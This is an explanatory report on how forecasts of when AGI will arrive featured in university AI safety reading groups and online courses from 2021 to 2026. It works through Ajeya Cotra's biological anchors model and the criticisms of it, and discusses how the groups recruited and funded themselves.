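# AGI timelines in university AI safety groups and introductory courses, 2021 to 2026

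## How the courses and student groups work

University AI safety groups are student societies that study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and help their members find work reducing them. They mainly offer newcomers a reading course lasting several weeks. The larger online courses, which also take working professionals, follow a similar format. Many of the groups grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The courses cover technical and political problems, as well as when AI might match or overtake human abilities. Timelines matter to students' career plans because a student who expects such systems in five years has reason to skip a doctorate they would gladly start if they expected them in forty.

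### AGI, transformative AI and timelines

People in the field use "timelines" to mean their beliefs about when a future event in AI will happen. The event is usually the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, but definitions vary. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of AI experts, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public, defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Someone with a looser definition will name an earlier year, even if they agree with the Institute's experts about what AI will be able to do and when.

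The other term is transformative AI. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, adopted it in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Transformative AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, distinguishes AGI, which refers to what a system can do, from transformative AI, which refers to effects on things like the economy and state power. A set of narrower systems that automated most scientific work could therefore be transformative without any of them being general, and a general system that cost too much to run might transform very little. Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it.

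A timeline is usually given as either a median year or a probability by a date, and the same forecast can sound surprisingly different in the two forms. When the Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 (strictly, that most of the panel would agree it existed). Assuming that it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% probability of AGI by 2039 and a 75% probability by 2065.

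Both versions are conditional on AGI arriving this century. If we allow for the one-in-five chance that it doesn't, the probability of AGI drops to about 20% by 2039 and about 40% by 2050, and the year by which AGI is as likely as not moves to somewhere between 2050 and 2065. These figures are rough because they treat the panel's medians as one person's beliefs. A 20-year-old planning a career should probably give the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 as much weight as the median date.

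A person with "short timelines" thinks AGI is likely within a few years. The number of years varies by speaker.

### What happens in a fellowship

Student groups call their reading courses fellowships, but participants are not paid. The courses usually run for six to ten weeks, in groups of three to ten people, according to the EA Forum's *Introductory fellowship* entry. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports effective altruism groups, describes an eight-week fellowship in its *Introductory fellowship guide to running and planning*, last updated in October 2023. Participants read for an hour to an hour and a half on their own, then meet weekly in groups of four to eight with a more experienced facilitator, who moderates the discussion. EA Cambridge, the city's effective altruism group, has offered a six-week version with groups of three to seven and added personal mentoring.

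Each week has core readings, which everyone should do, and optional ones. The Centre for Effective Altruism's introductory programme allows one to two hours for the core posts and up to another hour for an exercise, and lists everything else under "More to Explore". If a timeline forecast is in the core readings, the facilitator can expect the whole group to have it in mind during the discussion, whereas an optional forecast may be read by one keen participant or nobody. The Centre's staff say that they made many judgement calls and that other people would have drawn up a different list.

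Students can encounter claims about AI timelines in general courses on doing good. The *Introductory Fellowship* run by the effective altruism group at Williams College, a liberal arts college in Massachusetts, follows a typical order of topics. Fellows start with how to compare ways of helping people, then cover global poverty, animal suffering, pandemics and the long-run future. Week six is about AI and starts from the claim that expert opinion and several lines of argument suggest that transformative AI could arrive this century. Week seven covers critiques, and in week eight, the last, fellows discuss how to apply the course to their own lives, "particularly through your career".

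An AI safety fellowship has the same form but a narrower subject. *Cause-specific fellowships*, a guide to such programs, describes weekly meetings of about three to eight people around a fixed curriculum, which should give a coherent overview of one area with particular attention to career relevance. Some groups run both kinds. EA Warwick's *Reading Groups* page lists an eight-week introduction to effective altruism and a seven-week AI safety discussion group. The discussion group is held jointly with the university's AI society, and the organizers advertise it as "your entry door to a career in AI safety, ethics and governance".

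### From the first course to a research programme

The courses and groups exist to guide people into careers, and the organizations involved have never hidden this. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Post intro fellowship guide to running and planning* tells organizers that most of a group's impact comes from talented, altruistic people going into high-impact careers, and that they should choose later activities accordingly. Putting members in touch with the right people may do more than teaching them directly. The next steps include the movement's conferences (EA Global and the regional EAGx events), internships, and specialist courses such as those of BlueDot Impact, which now runs the best-known AI safety course.

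*AI Safety University Organizing* (2024) pools the experience of organizers from 13 AI safety groups. Students who finish the introductory programme may qualify for membership, and groups reserve some retreats, reading groups and research projects for members. For research training, the organizers generally preferred to send people to outside programmes such as SPAR, MARS and MATS, which pair newcomers with experienced researchers. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and online. According to Kairos, which runs it, participants work on a project for three months, typically for five to 20 hours a week.

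Few people need to take every step. A software engineer can apply to an online course without any contact with a student group, and a computer science student can join an AI safety group without being interested in effective altruism. By 2024 there were around 70 AI safety groups, and many had begun inside effective altruism groups before becoming more independent. The organizers in *AI Safety University Organizing* disagreed about how separate the groups should be from effective altruism. Some worried that the association would deter students curious about AI, while others valued the motivation and shared organizers that came with it.

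### Who supports and pays for the groups

The Centre for Effective Altruism also supported AI safety groups for a time, mostly because nobody else did. Its Organizer Support Program matched new organizers with experienced mentors, and by the end of 2023 it had tried this with AI safety groups for two semesters. In *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support*, Covarrubias (2023) planned to turn that work into a separate organization. He noted that the Centre's programmes still publicly focused on effective altruism and that AI safety groups had different needs, including technical training. He repeatedly uses the phrase "talent pipeline", the field's term for the route from curious student to employed researcher.

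The successor is Kairos, which launched in 2024. It took over SPAR and the mentoring programme for AI safety organizers that had started at the Centre. In 2025 its Pathfinder Fellowship replaced the University Organizer Fellowship, through which Open Philanthropy had directly funded organizers of AI safety groups. Pathfinder combines mentoring with a budget for meals, rooms and similar expenses. A group gets $500 to start with and later draws up a budget with its mentor. Some graduate students may also receive a stipend. The reading courses are also called fellowships, but Pathfinder supports the people who run them. Effective altruism groups cannot apply and must go to the Centre instead.

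Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). For most of its history it worked mainly for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and that partnership continues.

Organizers also meet at workshops called OASIS. According to Covarrubias, an early one was a small retreat in Berkeley, where Constellation, an AI safety research centre, helped leading organizers plan their semester. At the third, in August 2024, about 15 organizers voted on claims about how to run a group, including what to tell students about the risks.

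### From EA Cambridge to BlueDot Impact

The most important course for this report began in 2021 at EA Cambridge as AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF). Dewi Erwan ran it, and Richard Ngo, who had worked on AGI safety at DeepMind before moving to OpenAI, designed the curriculum. The first main week included a forecast of transformative AI. One cohort in 2021 had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators from around the world. EA Cambridge grouped participants by their prior knowledge of machine learning, with four to six people in each group, and the groups met for 90 minutes a week. The first half of the course covered why people worry about AGI, the second half covered technical proposals for making it safe, and a project followed. For the next round, the organizers offered facilitators $1,000 for eight weeks of work at two to three hours a week.

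The next round, in 2022, drew 450 applications. EA Cambridge offered places to 342 people, at a cost of £440 per student. The people running it then left to work on courses full-time and founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022, according to the organisation's *Who we are*. One of them, Bernardi, recalls in *Jamie Bernardi since St John's* that he took four years to reach the forefront of the field and concluded that newcomers needed a faster way in. In its launch announcement, BlueDot Impact said it wanted participants to engage "deeply and critically" with the literature and also to move into a new career.

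The course's audience included people who would go on to teach others. For early 2023, BlueDot Impact mainly wanted software engineers and technical students who could do alignment research (research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend). But it expected a quarter to a half of the participants to come from other backgrounds, and it expressly invited "community builders", people who organize groups. Most of the campus organizers in *AI Safety University Organizing* thought BlueDot's curricula were a strong foundation for their own. The timelines reading assigned in Cambridge or London could therefore affect what students learned on many other campuses, even if they never applied to BlueDot.

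BlueDot Impact's web pages give different figures for how many people have taken its courses. *About us* lists 400 participants in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and gives a total of over 10,000 for 2026. *AGI Strategy*, the page for its current starting course, also gives more than 10,000, both for alumni and for people trained since 2022. Another 2026 page on the site, a short description for outside readers, gives over 5,000 people trained since 2022. In 2024, the organization received roughly $5 million over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support 2024*.

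The two accounts also differ on funding and headquarters, with one listing $71 million raised and San Francisco, and the other $35 million and London. The pages don't explain why their totals for people taught differ, so BlueDot claims either more than 5,000 or more than 10,000. Neither total would be a count of people who have studied AGI timelines, because BlueDot also teaches biosecurity.

### What a syllabus is evidence of

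A dated syllabus proves that a reading was assigned, but it is weak evidence that anyone did it. During the 2022 course, the staff did not know whether participants were doing the readings or, for many sessions, who had attended. BlueDot later built a platform on which participants tick off each item, but student groups still have this problem. The organizers in *AI Safety University Organizing* were very confident that groups should read during the session, because many participants do not read thoroughly at home.

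A syllabus is also a poor guide to why a text was assigned. In late 2021 a former participant pointed out that AGISF's week on goals assumed an AGI would have large-scale goals of its own. Ngo agreed and swapped in part of a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The assigned part included a section headed "Timelines", so a count of readings on timelines would include it, even though Ngo had added it in response to the criticism about goals.

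Students also hear about timelines outside the readings. Two facilitators with the same reading list can run very different discussions, and students may remember an organizer's own guess over dinner longer than a 30-minute article. Applicants to BlueDot Impact's starting course see a line from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, before they get a syllabus. It says, in effect, that AI could surpass almost all humans at almost everything shortly after 2027.

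Participants' beliefs about AGI timelines are the hardest thing to establish, because some people read a forecast to argue with it and others arrive already convinced. The best outcome data on the 2022 course concern jobs. BlueDot found that 18 of the 342 people were working on AI safety when they were accepted, and that 123 were doing so about full-time by 2024. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to work in the field. These figures don't show what any of them thought about when AGI would arrive, before or after the course.

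## Biological anchors in the first AGI safety curriculum, 2021 to 2023

Before their first group discussion, participants in the late-2021 version of AGI Safety Fundamentals read a forecast of when AGI might arrive. Richard Ngo assigned four core readings for that week. Nate Soares's "Four background claims" gives reasons to think that work on AGI safety might matter, and Ngo's "AGI safety from first principles" discusses what AGI means. In "The Bitter Lesson", the AI pioneer Rich Sutton argues from the field's history that general methods win because they can use more computing power. The fourth reading was a summary by Holden Karnofsky, of Open Philanthropy, of a forecasting method called biological anchors. Ngo expected the summary to take 30 of the week's 80 minutes of core reading.

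If progress comes mainly from computing power, as Sutton's essay argues, a forecaster can try to estimate how much AGI needs and when someone will be able to buy that much. Ngo told participants that the most comprehensive report on the subject had done this for neural networks as large as human brains. It concluded that training them to do highly impactful tasks would probably be feasible "within the next four decades", though Ngo added that the estimate was highly uncertain.

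Four decades from 2021 is 2061, well into the working lives of most people on the course. The phrase doesn't show how widely the model's estimates were spread, including about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036. "Feasible" also doesn't mean "built", because the model estimates when someone could afford to train such a system, and the project could still run late or never happen.

The "Timelines" and "Incentives" sections of Joe Carlsmith's report, which Ngo had added to week two, were also core readings, so anyone who did all the reading would have seen arrival dates in both of the first two weeks.

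The course's earliest participants may have read less about timelines. *Technical AI Safety Reading List* is an undated adaptation of a Cambridge syllabus. Its required readings for week one are Paul Christiano's "Three impacts of machine intelligence", part of Ngo's essay, and "The Bitter Lesson", none of which is a forecast. A short summary of the biological anchors report is optional reading in weeks three and four. The list is probably based on the early 2021 version of the course, since it requires an essay on goal-directed agents that Ngo had made optional by the end of that year. Whoever adapted it may have rearranged the readings, so it is only weak evidence that Ngo moved the forecast from optional to required reading during the course's first year.

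### How the method works

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, posted the report on LessWrong in September 2020 under the title *Draft report on AI timelines*. She described her estimates as "very much in flux" and asked people not to share the key graphs on social media. She also wrote that there might be errors and that the conclusions were not Open Philanthropy's official view. A year later the forecast was required reading on Ngo's course.

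Few participants would have read all of the original report, which runs to more than 200 pages. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, thought the report had probably been a major influence on AI safety researchers even though few people had read it in full. This made summaries like Karnofsky's unusually important.

Karnofsky's summary, *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), starts from the cost of training. An AI model learns through a huge amount of trial and error. A speech recognition model, for example, guesses what someone said in a recording, is given the right answer, and repeats this millions of times. Training costs more for bigger models and more complex tasks. Cotra therefore asks how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and when somebody will be able to pay for it. She measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP),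 which are single steps of arithmetic.

Ajeya Cotra's calculation assumes that developers train a transformative model in a single enormous run. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in his review, *Biological Anchors* (2022), that she thought a gradual change, more like the Industrial Revolution, might be more likely. She first treated the single run as an upper bound on the difficulty, later found reasons to treat it as a lower bound, and compromised by making it her central estimate.

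Nobody knows how much computation such a run would need, so Cotra borrowed reference points from biology. These are the anchors:

- The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up.
- The evolution anchor is the computation that all animal brains performed over the course of evolution.
- The genome anchor assumes a model that does about as much computation per second as a brain, with as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the human genome has bytes.
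- The three neural network anchors assume a similar amount of computation per second, but with as many parameters as today's kinds of network would have at that scale. They differ in how long the model has to work at something before it finds out how well it did, which Cotra calls the horizon.

She then gave each anchor a weight. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, the short-, medium- and long-horizon neural network anchors received 15%, 30% and 20%, for a total of 65%. The lifetime anchor, which implies the earliest dates, received only 5%.

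### The short-horizon anchor, worked through

In the third part of *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) starts the calculation for the neural network anchors with a central estimate of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a human brain. She multiplies this by ten to allow for the state of AI design in 2020, which gives a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time the model takes to do what a person does in a second. For a language model, that could be the time it takes to process three or four words.

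Cotra derived the number of parameters from the same figure. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and she estimated that a model working at human speed would need to process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. She based that range on how often synapses fire, how fast people talk and read, and how quickly they react. These numbers imply between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Her central value was 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a brain.

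The training cost is then a product:

*training FLOP = F × H × KP^α*

F is the FLOP per subjective second, and H is the horizon in subjective seconds. The last term is the number of horizons of experience the model needs, which grows with its parameter count P. Cotra took K and α from machine learning theory and from experiments on how much data larger networks need.

H was her biggest source of uncertainty, and she considered values from one second to several years plausible. A customer service model can probably learn most of its job from short exchanges, because a reply usually depends on the last few sentences. But a transformative model might need the abilities that let people carry out long plans. Natural selection shaped those abilities over generations lasting many years, so perhaps training would need similarly long episodes. Her median estimate was about 10³¹ FLOP at the short end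 of this range and about 10³⁸ FLOP at the long end.

Dividing these totals by F shows roughly how much experience they represent. The short-horizon model would train for about 10¹⁵ subjective seconds, or some 30 million years, and the long-horizon model for about 300 trillion years.

Cotra assumed that in 2025 a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion, or 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the short-horizon requirement every three years, so it would fall from 10³¹ FLOP in 2020 to about 3 × 10³⁰ in 2025. The 2025 requirement would then be about 8,000 times what $1 billion would buy, a gap of 13 doublings.

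Under Cotra's assumptions, the price of computation halves every two and a half years (0.4 doublings a year), spending on the largest run doubles every two years (0.5), and better algorithms add another 0.33. At the combined rate of 1.23 doublings a year, 13 doublings take ten and a half years, so the run becomes affordable in 2035.

The table below repeats the calculation, changing one assumption at a time. It uses Cotra's midpoints and steady trends, whereas her model uses full probability distributions, so the differences between rows are more informative than the exact years.

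| Assumptions | When the run becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| Cotra's, short-horizon anchor | mid-2035 |
| The requirement is ten times larger | early 2038 |
| Spending doubles every three years | early 2037 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year, up to a limit of a hundredfold | late 2033 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year, with no limit | late 2027 |
| Lifetime anchor (about 10²⁸ FLOP, halving every three and a half years) | late 2027 |

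A tenfold error in the compute requirement changes the forecast date by only less than three years. Assumptions about algorithmic progress matter more. Cotra assumed that better algorithms could cut the short-horizon requirement by a factor of about 100 at most. With that limit, much faster progress brings the date forward by less than two years, compared with almost eight without it.

Other limits affect the larger anchors. Cotra capped spending at 1% of the leading economy's GDP. With US GDP at about $21 trillion in 2020, that is roughly $210 billion, which her trend would reach around 2040. If algorithms have also stopped improving by then, compute grows only as hardware gets cheaper, taking about eight years for each further factor of ten. This slow growth is why the long-horizon anchor, which requires ten million times as much compute as the short-horizon one, puts so much of the probability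 in the second half of the century.

Cotra ran this comparison for every year and every anchor and combined the results using her weights. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives the 2020 results as roughly a 15% probability of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. She wrote that these were close to her overall view at the time.

She also published a conservative and an aggressive version. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a check of the forecasts that Karnofsky relied on, compares them with her best guess. The probability of transformative AI by 2036 is 2% in the conservative version, 18% in the best guess and 45% in the aggressive one. By 2100 the estimates are closer, at 60%, 80% and 90%. The model is therefore much better support for the claim that transformative AI will probably arrive this century than for any claim about whether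 a student should expect it by age 35.

### The main objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, thought the whole approach was flawed. Alexander returned to the dispute in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which attributes two main arguments to Yudkowsky. The first is that the anchors are not reliable guides to what an artificial system needs. The second is that researchers would find a new paradigm, and no steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent that change. For example, nobody could build an airplane in 1900, but people could by 1920.

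Yudkowsky concluded that AGI would come sooner than Cotra's median date. He argued that if existing methods would not produce AGI until the 2050s, people would look for better ones and probably find them before then. A student who heard only that a famous critic had rejected biological anchors might easily have assumed that he expected AGI later than Cotra did.

Alexander replies to the first argument that the strangest anchors hardly affect the result. The very high and very low ones roughly cancel out, and if you keep only the human brain with a horizon of hours to days, the estimate barely changes. This shows that the forecast doesn't depend on the evolution anchor, but not that the brain is the right comparison, and Alexander admits that the anchors' apparent success could be luck. On the second argument, he writes that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky seemed to predict had happened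 by early 2026.

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky says he agrees with most of the specific weaknesses people have pointed out to him but still finds the method useful. He uses it to set bounds on when transformative AI might arrive, which is much less demanding than estimating a median year.

That defence works only if the high anchors are high enough. The evolution anchor counts only what happened inside animals' brains, so it may not be a safe upper bound, even though evolution was a blind and wasteful process that eventually produced human intelligence. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, objected that rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating the animals' environment, which could increase the computation needed by many factors of ten.

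The blogger Nostalgebraist made a different complaint, that Cotra had built a complicated model around the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and denser computer chips, continues. The complaint has some merit. In Cotra's model, hardware can keep getting cheaper until a dollar buys 10²⁴ FLOP, which at her rate takes until the late 2070s, and with fifty years of falling prices even a very wasteful training run starts to look affordable. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions and that Cotra's is still useful because it turns them into a date. The complaint also matters less for the lower anchors, since in the short-horizon example hardware prices need to fall for only another decade.

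Nostalgebraist also briefly mentioned that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on a single paper about image classifiers. She had acknowledged this herself and said she spent less time on this part than on any other. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2022) similarly criticizes her for putting most of her effort into the computation requirement, which spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little into prices, algorithms and spending.

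Some of the report's admirers thought that errors like these did little damage to the framework. A commenter on Cotra's draft called it the best thing ever written on AI timelines and compared it to a climate model, though this commenter thought her requirements were much too high. A reader who expects data to be a bigger obstacle than computation can raise the requirement and see how the date changes. But few readers will ever build their own version. Most will remember the median, and that almost certainly includes anyone who has half an hour for Karnofsky's summary before a group discussion.

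### Revisions, and what went wrong

In August 2022 Cotra moved her own median from about 2050 to about 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, published an extended version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043.

Alexander thinks the original forecast came out too late mainly because it underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra's main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who had retrained six image recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. They found that matching the best model of 2012 took 44 times less computation by 2019, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate for transformative AI because, she reasoned, large groups of researchers could optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not yet for a system that didn't exist.

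The adjustment went in the wrong direction. Researchers later found that measured progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like the image benchmark. Alexander, relying on a 2025 review by John Crox that used Epoch AI's data, puts the real gain at about 200% a year, while Cotra had assumed 30%. Cotra's and Davidson's figures for spending and hardware prices held up well, though neither had allowed for longer training runs.

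Alexander says that the two forecasters expected effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for how efficiently developers can use it) to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. The 3.6 figure is hard to match to Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025, which multiply out to about 2.4 and would make the gap even wider than he suggests. When Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's version of the model, it gave 2030.

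This account persuasively explains why one forecast differs from another, but it doesn't show that Cotra was wrong about the date. Alexander treats her original median as implausible because current estimates, in his view, run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and he favors the recalculated 2030 because it fits the prevailing mood in 2026. AGI has not arrived, so he is judging her forecast against other forecasts. The forecasts he chose leave out those of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose conditional median that year was 2050. Their match with Cotra's original median is partly a coincidence, since they were forecasting AGI and she was forecasting transformative AI, but 2050 was clearly still a date that informed people would defend.

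Alexander's evidence on horizons has a similar weakness. He argues that the shortest horizons can be ruled out because AI systems are not yet transformative even though they can now do tasks that take people hours. He cites METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. But this differs from Cotra's horizon, which is about how long a model must wait for feedback during training, and a model could learn from short episodes and still manage long tasks.

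The better-supported criticism is that Cotra's model was overconfident. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that she had entered the rate of algorithmic progress and the price trend as single values rather than ranges. Using ranges would have given more weight to very early dates. The model gave less than a 10% chance of timelines as short as the median that Alexander reports for 2026.

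### Ngo's advice to discussion groups

In 2022 the course gave the forecast a slightly larger share of its first week, with Karnofsky's summary making up 30 of the 75 minutes of reading. Ngo cut the time allowed for Sutton from 15 minutes to five and added a short essay by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, which argues that new behaviours tend to emerge unpredictably as AI systems get larger. The course kept the sentence about the next four decades but moved Carlsmith's "Timelines" section to the further readings in week two.

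In the notes for the first week, Ngo also asked participants to "try to avoid focusing disproportionately on the reading about timelines". He wrote that most of the curriculum does not depend on strong claims about when AGI will arise, and suggested that participants consider what evidence would change their expectations in either direction.

The advice fits the rest of the syllabus well. In the following weeks participants learned why it is hard to specify what an AI system should do, and how a system might pick up the wrong goal in training. These arguments don't depend on whether AGI is ten years away or fifty. But the date did matter to participants who were choosing a career. Ngo's question about evidence would have been a good way to address this, because a group that took it seriously might have noticed how little Cotra knew about algorithmic progress, and that new data on it could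 change her forecast by years.

The same note described the forecast as "fairly consistent" with a survey of machine learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, published in 2017. This is fair for the survey's best-known question. The researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at all tasks within 45 years, or by about 2061. That is around a decade after Cotra's median and at the end of the four decades that Ngo mentioned. But when asked when AI would automate all human jobs, the researchers gave an answer of about 120 years. The two answers are hard to reconcile, because a machine that is better than people at every task ought to be able to do every job.

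Cotra's median agrees with the survey's first answer but not its second, so the survey supports it only weakly. The survey and the report also measured different things, since the researchers were guessing when machines would outperform people and Cotra was estimating when a training run would become affordable. The curriculum's optional readings included other evidence, such as a newer survey from 2022 and two pieces on trends in computing power and algorithms.

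### The 2023 list and the local copies

The 2023 course no longer included Karnofsky's summary. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* lists nine main resources, totaling an hour and 50 minutes, including Alexander's 2022 essay "Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work". Karnofsky had explained a method he found useful, but Alexander questioned in his title whether it worked, so participants in 2023 had more reason to debate the forecast. They were still studying the 2020 version, though, and Cotra had already moved her median ten years earlier.

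The rest of the unit had changed too. "The Bitter Lesson" and the 2017 survey were optional, and an essay about the intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates sharply as AI systems improve themselves, had moved from the third week to the first. This matters for timelines because someone who expects an explosion will care less about when AI becomes fully transformative and more about when it can do AI research. Cotra's 2020 model had no term for that feedback, and Davidson added one only in 2023.

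Student groups copied the course and changed parts of it. Columbia University's effective altruism group, CUEA, ran a reading group with four weeks of reading and four weeks of projects. The syllabus is undated but includes an article from 2022. Its project instructions and some of its reading descriptions repeat whole sentences from the Cambridge course. Columbia's organizers called the first week "A Short What, Why, and When of AGI" and required Karnofsky's summary before the meeting. They assigned Carlsmith's section on timelines in week two, as the Cambridge course had in late 2021.

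CUEA left out Sutton's essay, so its students got the forecast without the argument that computing power drives progress. It assigned the reading because timelines are important for working out which technical and governance work might be most pressing, a reason in tension with Ngo's advice. The two claims can both be true, since an argument about misaligned goals does not depend on when AGI arrives, but a decision about what to work on often does. Still, facilitators at Columbia had a reason to continue the discussion of timelines, whereas those in Cambridge had a reason to move on.

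Columbia's optional readings included arguments on both sides. Week one had another article by Karnofsky, in which he argued that transformative AI will probably come within the lifetimes of young people alive today. Week two had a collection of counter-arguments and the talk "How sure are we about this AI stuff?" by Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who had questioned the classic arguments for AI risk.

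An AI governance reading list from around 2021 instead assigned two opposing core readings for its week on forecasting. The first was an analysis finding that the computation used in leading AI models had doubled every 3.4 months, which the list presented as a reason to expect dramatic progress soon. The second was a reply arguing that the same trend implies the opposite. Cotra's report was among the further readings. Students on that course would have had to choose between two interpretations of the same data, which is probably better practice than checking one forecast against a survey.

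In a write-up of AGI Safety Fundamentals, one participant reported knowing the vocabulary and the main threat scenarios, and feeling more confident about asking questions of people who knew more. They wished the course had included more counter-arguments to the classic case for AI risk, and had heard that the Stanford group had added some to its version.

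## Rapid growth of student groups and the first complaints about recruiting, 2022

In the spring of 2022, student groups at Oxford, Stanford, Harvard, MIT and five other places, including Cambridge, ran the AGISF course, and Columbia's organizers ran their own version. AI safety was still a small part of campus effective altruism. An organizer who wanted more AI safety groups counted over 80 effective altruism groups at universities around the world, but only 16 with significant AI safety activities, such as a reading course. By November the organizer put that number at about 30.

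Both of the AI safety counts are rough. The list behind the first one actually has 17 groups, and the organizer asked anyone left out to get in touch, so some of the later additions may have already existed when the list was made. Growth was the aim, though. A presentation to prospective effective altruism organizers showed 15 schools in spring 2021, 65 in autumn 2022 and perhaps 200 in 2024. Its makers hoped that by then most students at the top 200 universities would hear about effective altruism. The Centre for Effective Altruism reportedly told people considering campus jobs that they could manage a multi-million-dollar budget within three years.

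### The case for AI safety groups

Supporters of AI safety groups argued that most students, even those interested in AI, had never heard of the problem, and that many of them would never join an effective altruism group. Their best example was Georgia Tech, where 33 people took the course between February and April 2022. About 30 of them had no previous involvement with the university's effective altruism group, which was only six months old when the course began. Afterwards, about 15 planned to work in AI safety. Some of them may have already had that plan when they signed up, and some may not have gone on to work in the field, but 15 is still an impressive number for a new group.

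About 70 people came to the first talk in a series at Oxford, and a weekly reading group at Imperial College London attracted 10 to 20, mostly master's and doctoral students. The organizer who did the counting suggested that ten hours or more of learning about AI safety was enough preparation to start a group, and that students with no time to run a course could spend a couple of hours advertising the online one from Cambridge.

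The same organizer advised groups to leave "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of their publicity to seem more mainstream. Georgia Tech's adverts mentioned current research in deep learning and making AI systems safe and beneficial. Anyone who filled in a one-minute form got a free copy of *Human Compatible*, a book about AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Careful wording also mattered for safety, since excitement about AGI might lead some students to help build it faster. But a student who answered an advert that didn't mention AGI could find a forecast of its arrival in the first week's reading.

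The draft publicity at Stanford was much more direct. Mukobi's *The Tree of Life* (2022), a plan for a new AI safety group there, includes a draft invitation that says transformative AI "could come within our lifetimes" and that a lot of evidence suggests it will be bad for the world by default. Mukobi called the wording a placeholder and meant to get help with it before inviting anyone. In a vote two years later, AI safety organizers also preferred to name catastrophic risk openly.

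Stanford's effective altruism group had decided to split off its AI work for two reasons. Its AI events were attracting students the organizers had never met, including some who had heard of the introductory fellowship and chosen not to apply. Some existing members also felt the group had become all about AI and had no room for other causes.

Organizers of the new group would email the whole university, speak at the start of lectures, and use free food and books to attract students to an introductory session. Those who signed up would take a reading course, which Mukobi called the "Funnel" because it would also show who was suited to the work. The most promising would become core members, with regular one-to-one meetings and help finding a job. He estimated that an organizer working ten hours a week could support 16 people on the course and five core members.

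Mukobi planned to measure success mainly by the number of students who went into useful AI safety careers because of the group. He thought maximizing this number alone was probably a bad strategy, so he also planned to look at how good the graduates were at their work and what the rest of the university thought of the group. By June 2023 the group had moved a long way from these plans, so the plans are better evidence of what organizers hoped for in 2022 than of what students experienced.

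### Recruiting when time may be short

"Within our lifetimes" could mean sixty years to a student. Organizers who expected AGI sooner had to consider how long it takes to train someone. In June 2022 this became an argument for building the movement at once, because recruits need years to become useful and anyone who will help in the last years before AGI has to start now. The reply was that short timelines favour direct work. If only a few years are left, an organizer who could do research should do that rather than spend a year looking for people who will be ready too late.

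Which side is right depends largely on how long recruits take to start doing useful work. Suppose an organizer gives up a year of research and recruits two people who would otherwise never have joined the field, and each takes four years to become as useful as the organizer. If AGI arrives in 20 years, the recruits will have done 32 years of work between them, compared with the one year the organizer lost. If it arrives in five years, they will have done two years of work, and if it arrives in four, none.

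In this example, recruiting breaks even when AGI is four and a half years away. If the recruits first need doctorates and take seven years, the break-even point moves to seven and a half years. Finding four recruits instead of two moves it by only three months. So two organizers can agree about when AGI will arrive and how persuasive they are but disagree about whether to recruit, because one is thinking of first-year undergraduates and the other of people finishing a doctorate.

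The example assumes that neither recruit would have joined the field without the organizer, which favors recruiting. If both would have found the field on their own two years later, the gain is at most four years of work, even if AGI is 20 years away. Which year the organizer loses also matters, because a student who starts a research career a year late misses a year at the end, when they would have been most skilled.

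Mukobi's plan made sense only if a fairly long delay was acceptable. He thought the field might be able to take in many more people in four years, the usual length of an American undergraduate degree. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups*, later advice for organizers, instead recommends putting graduate students and skilled researchers first, because they could have an impact within two to three years. On this view, a short timeline affects whom groups should recruit more than whether they should recruit at all.

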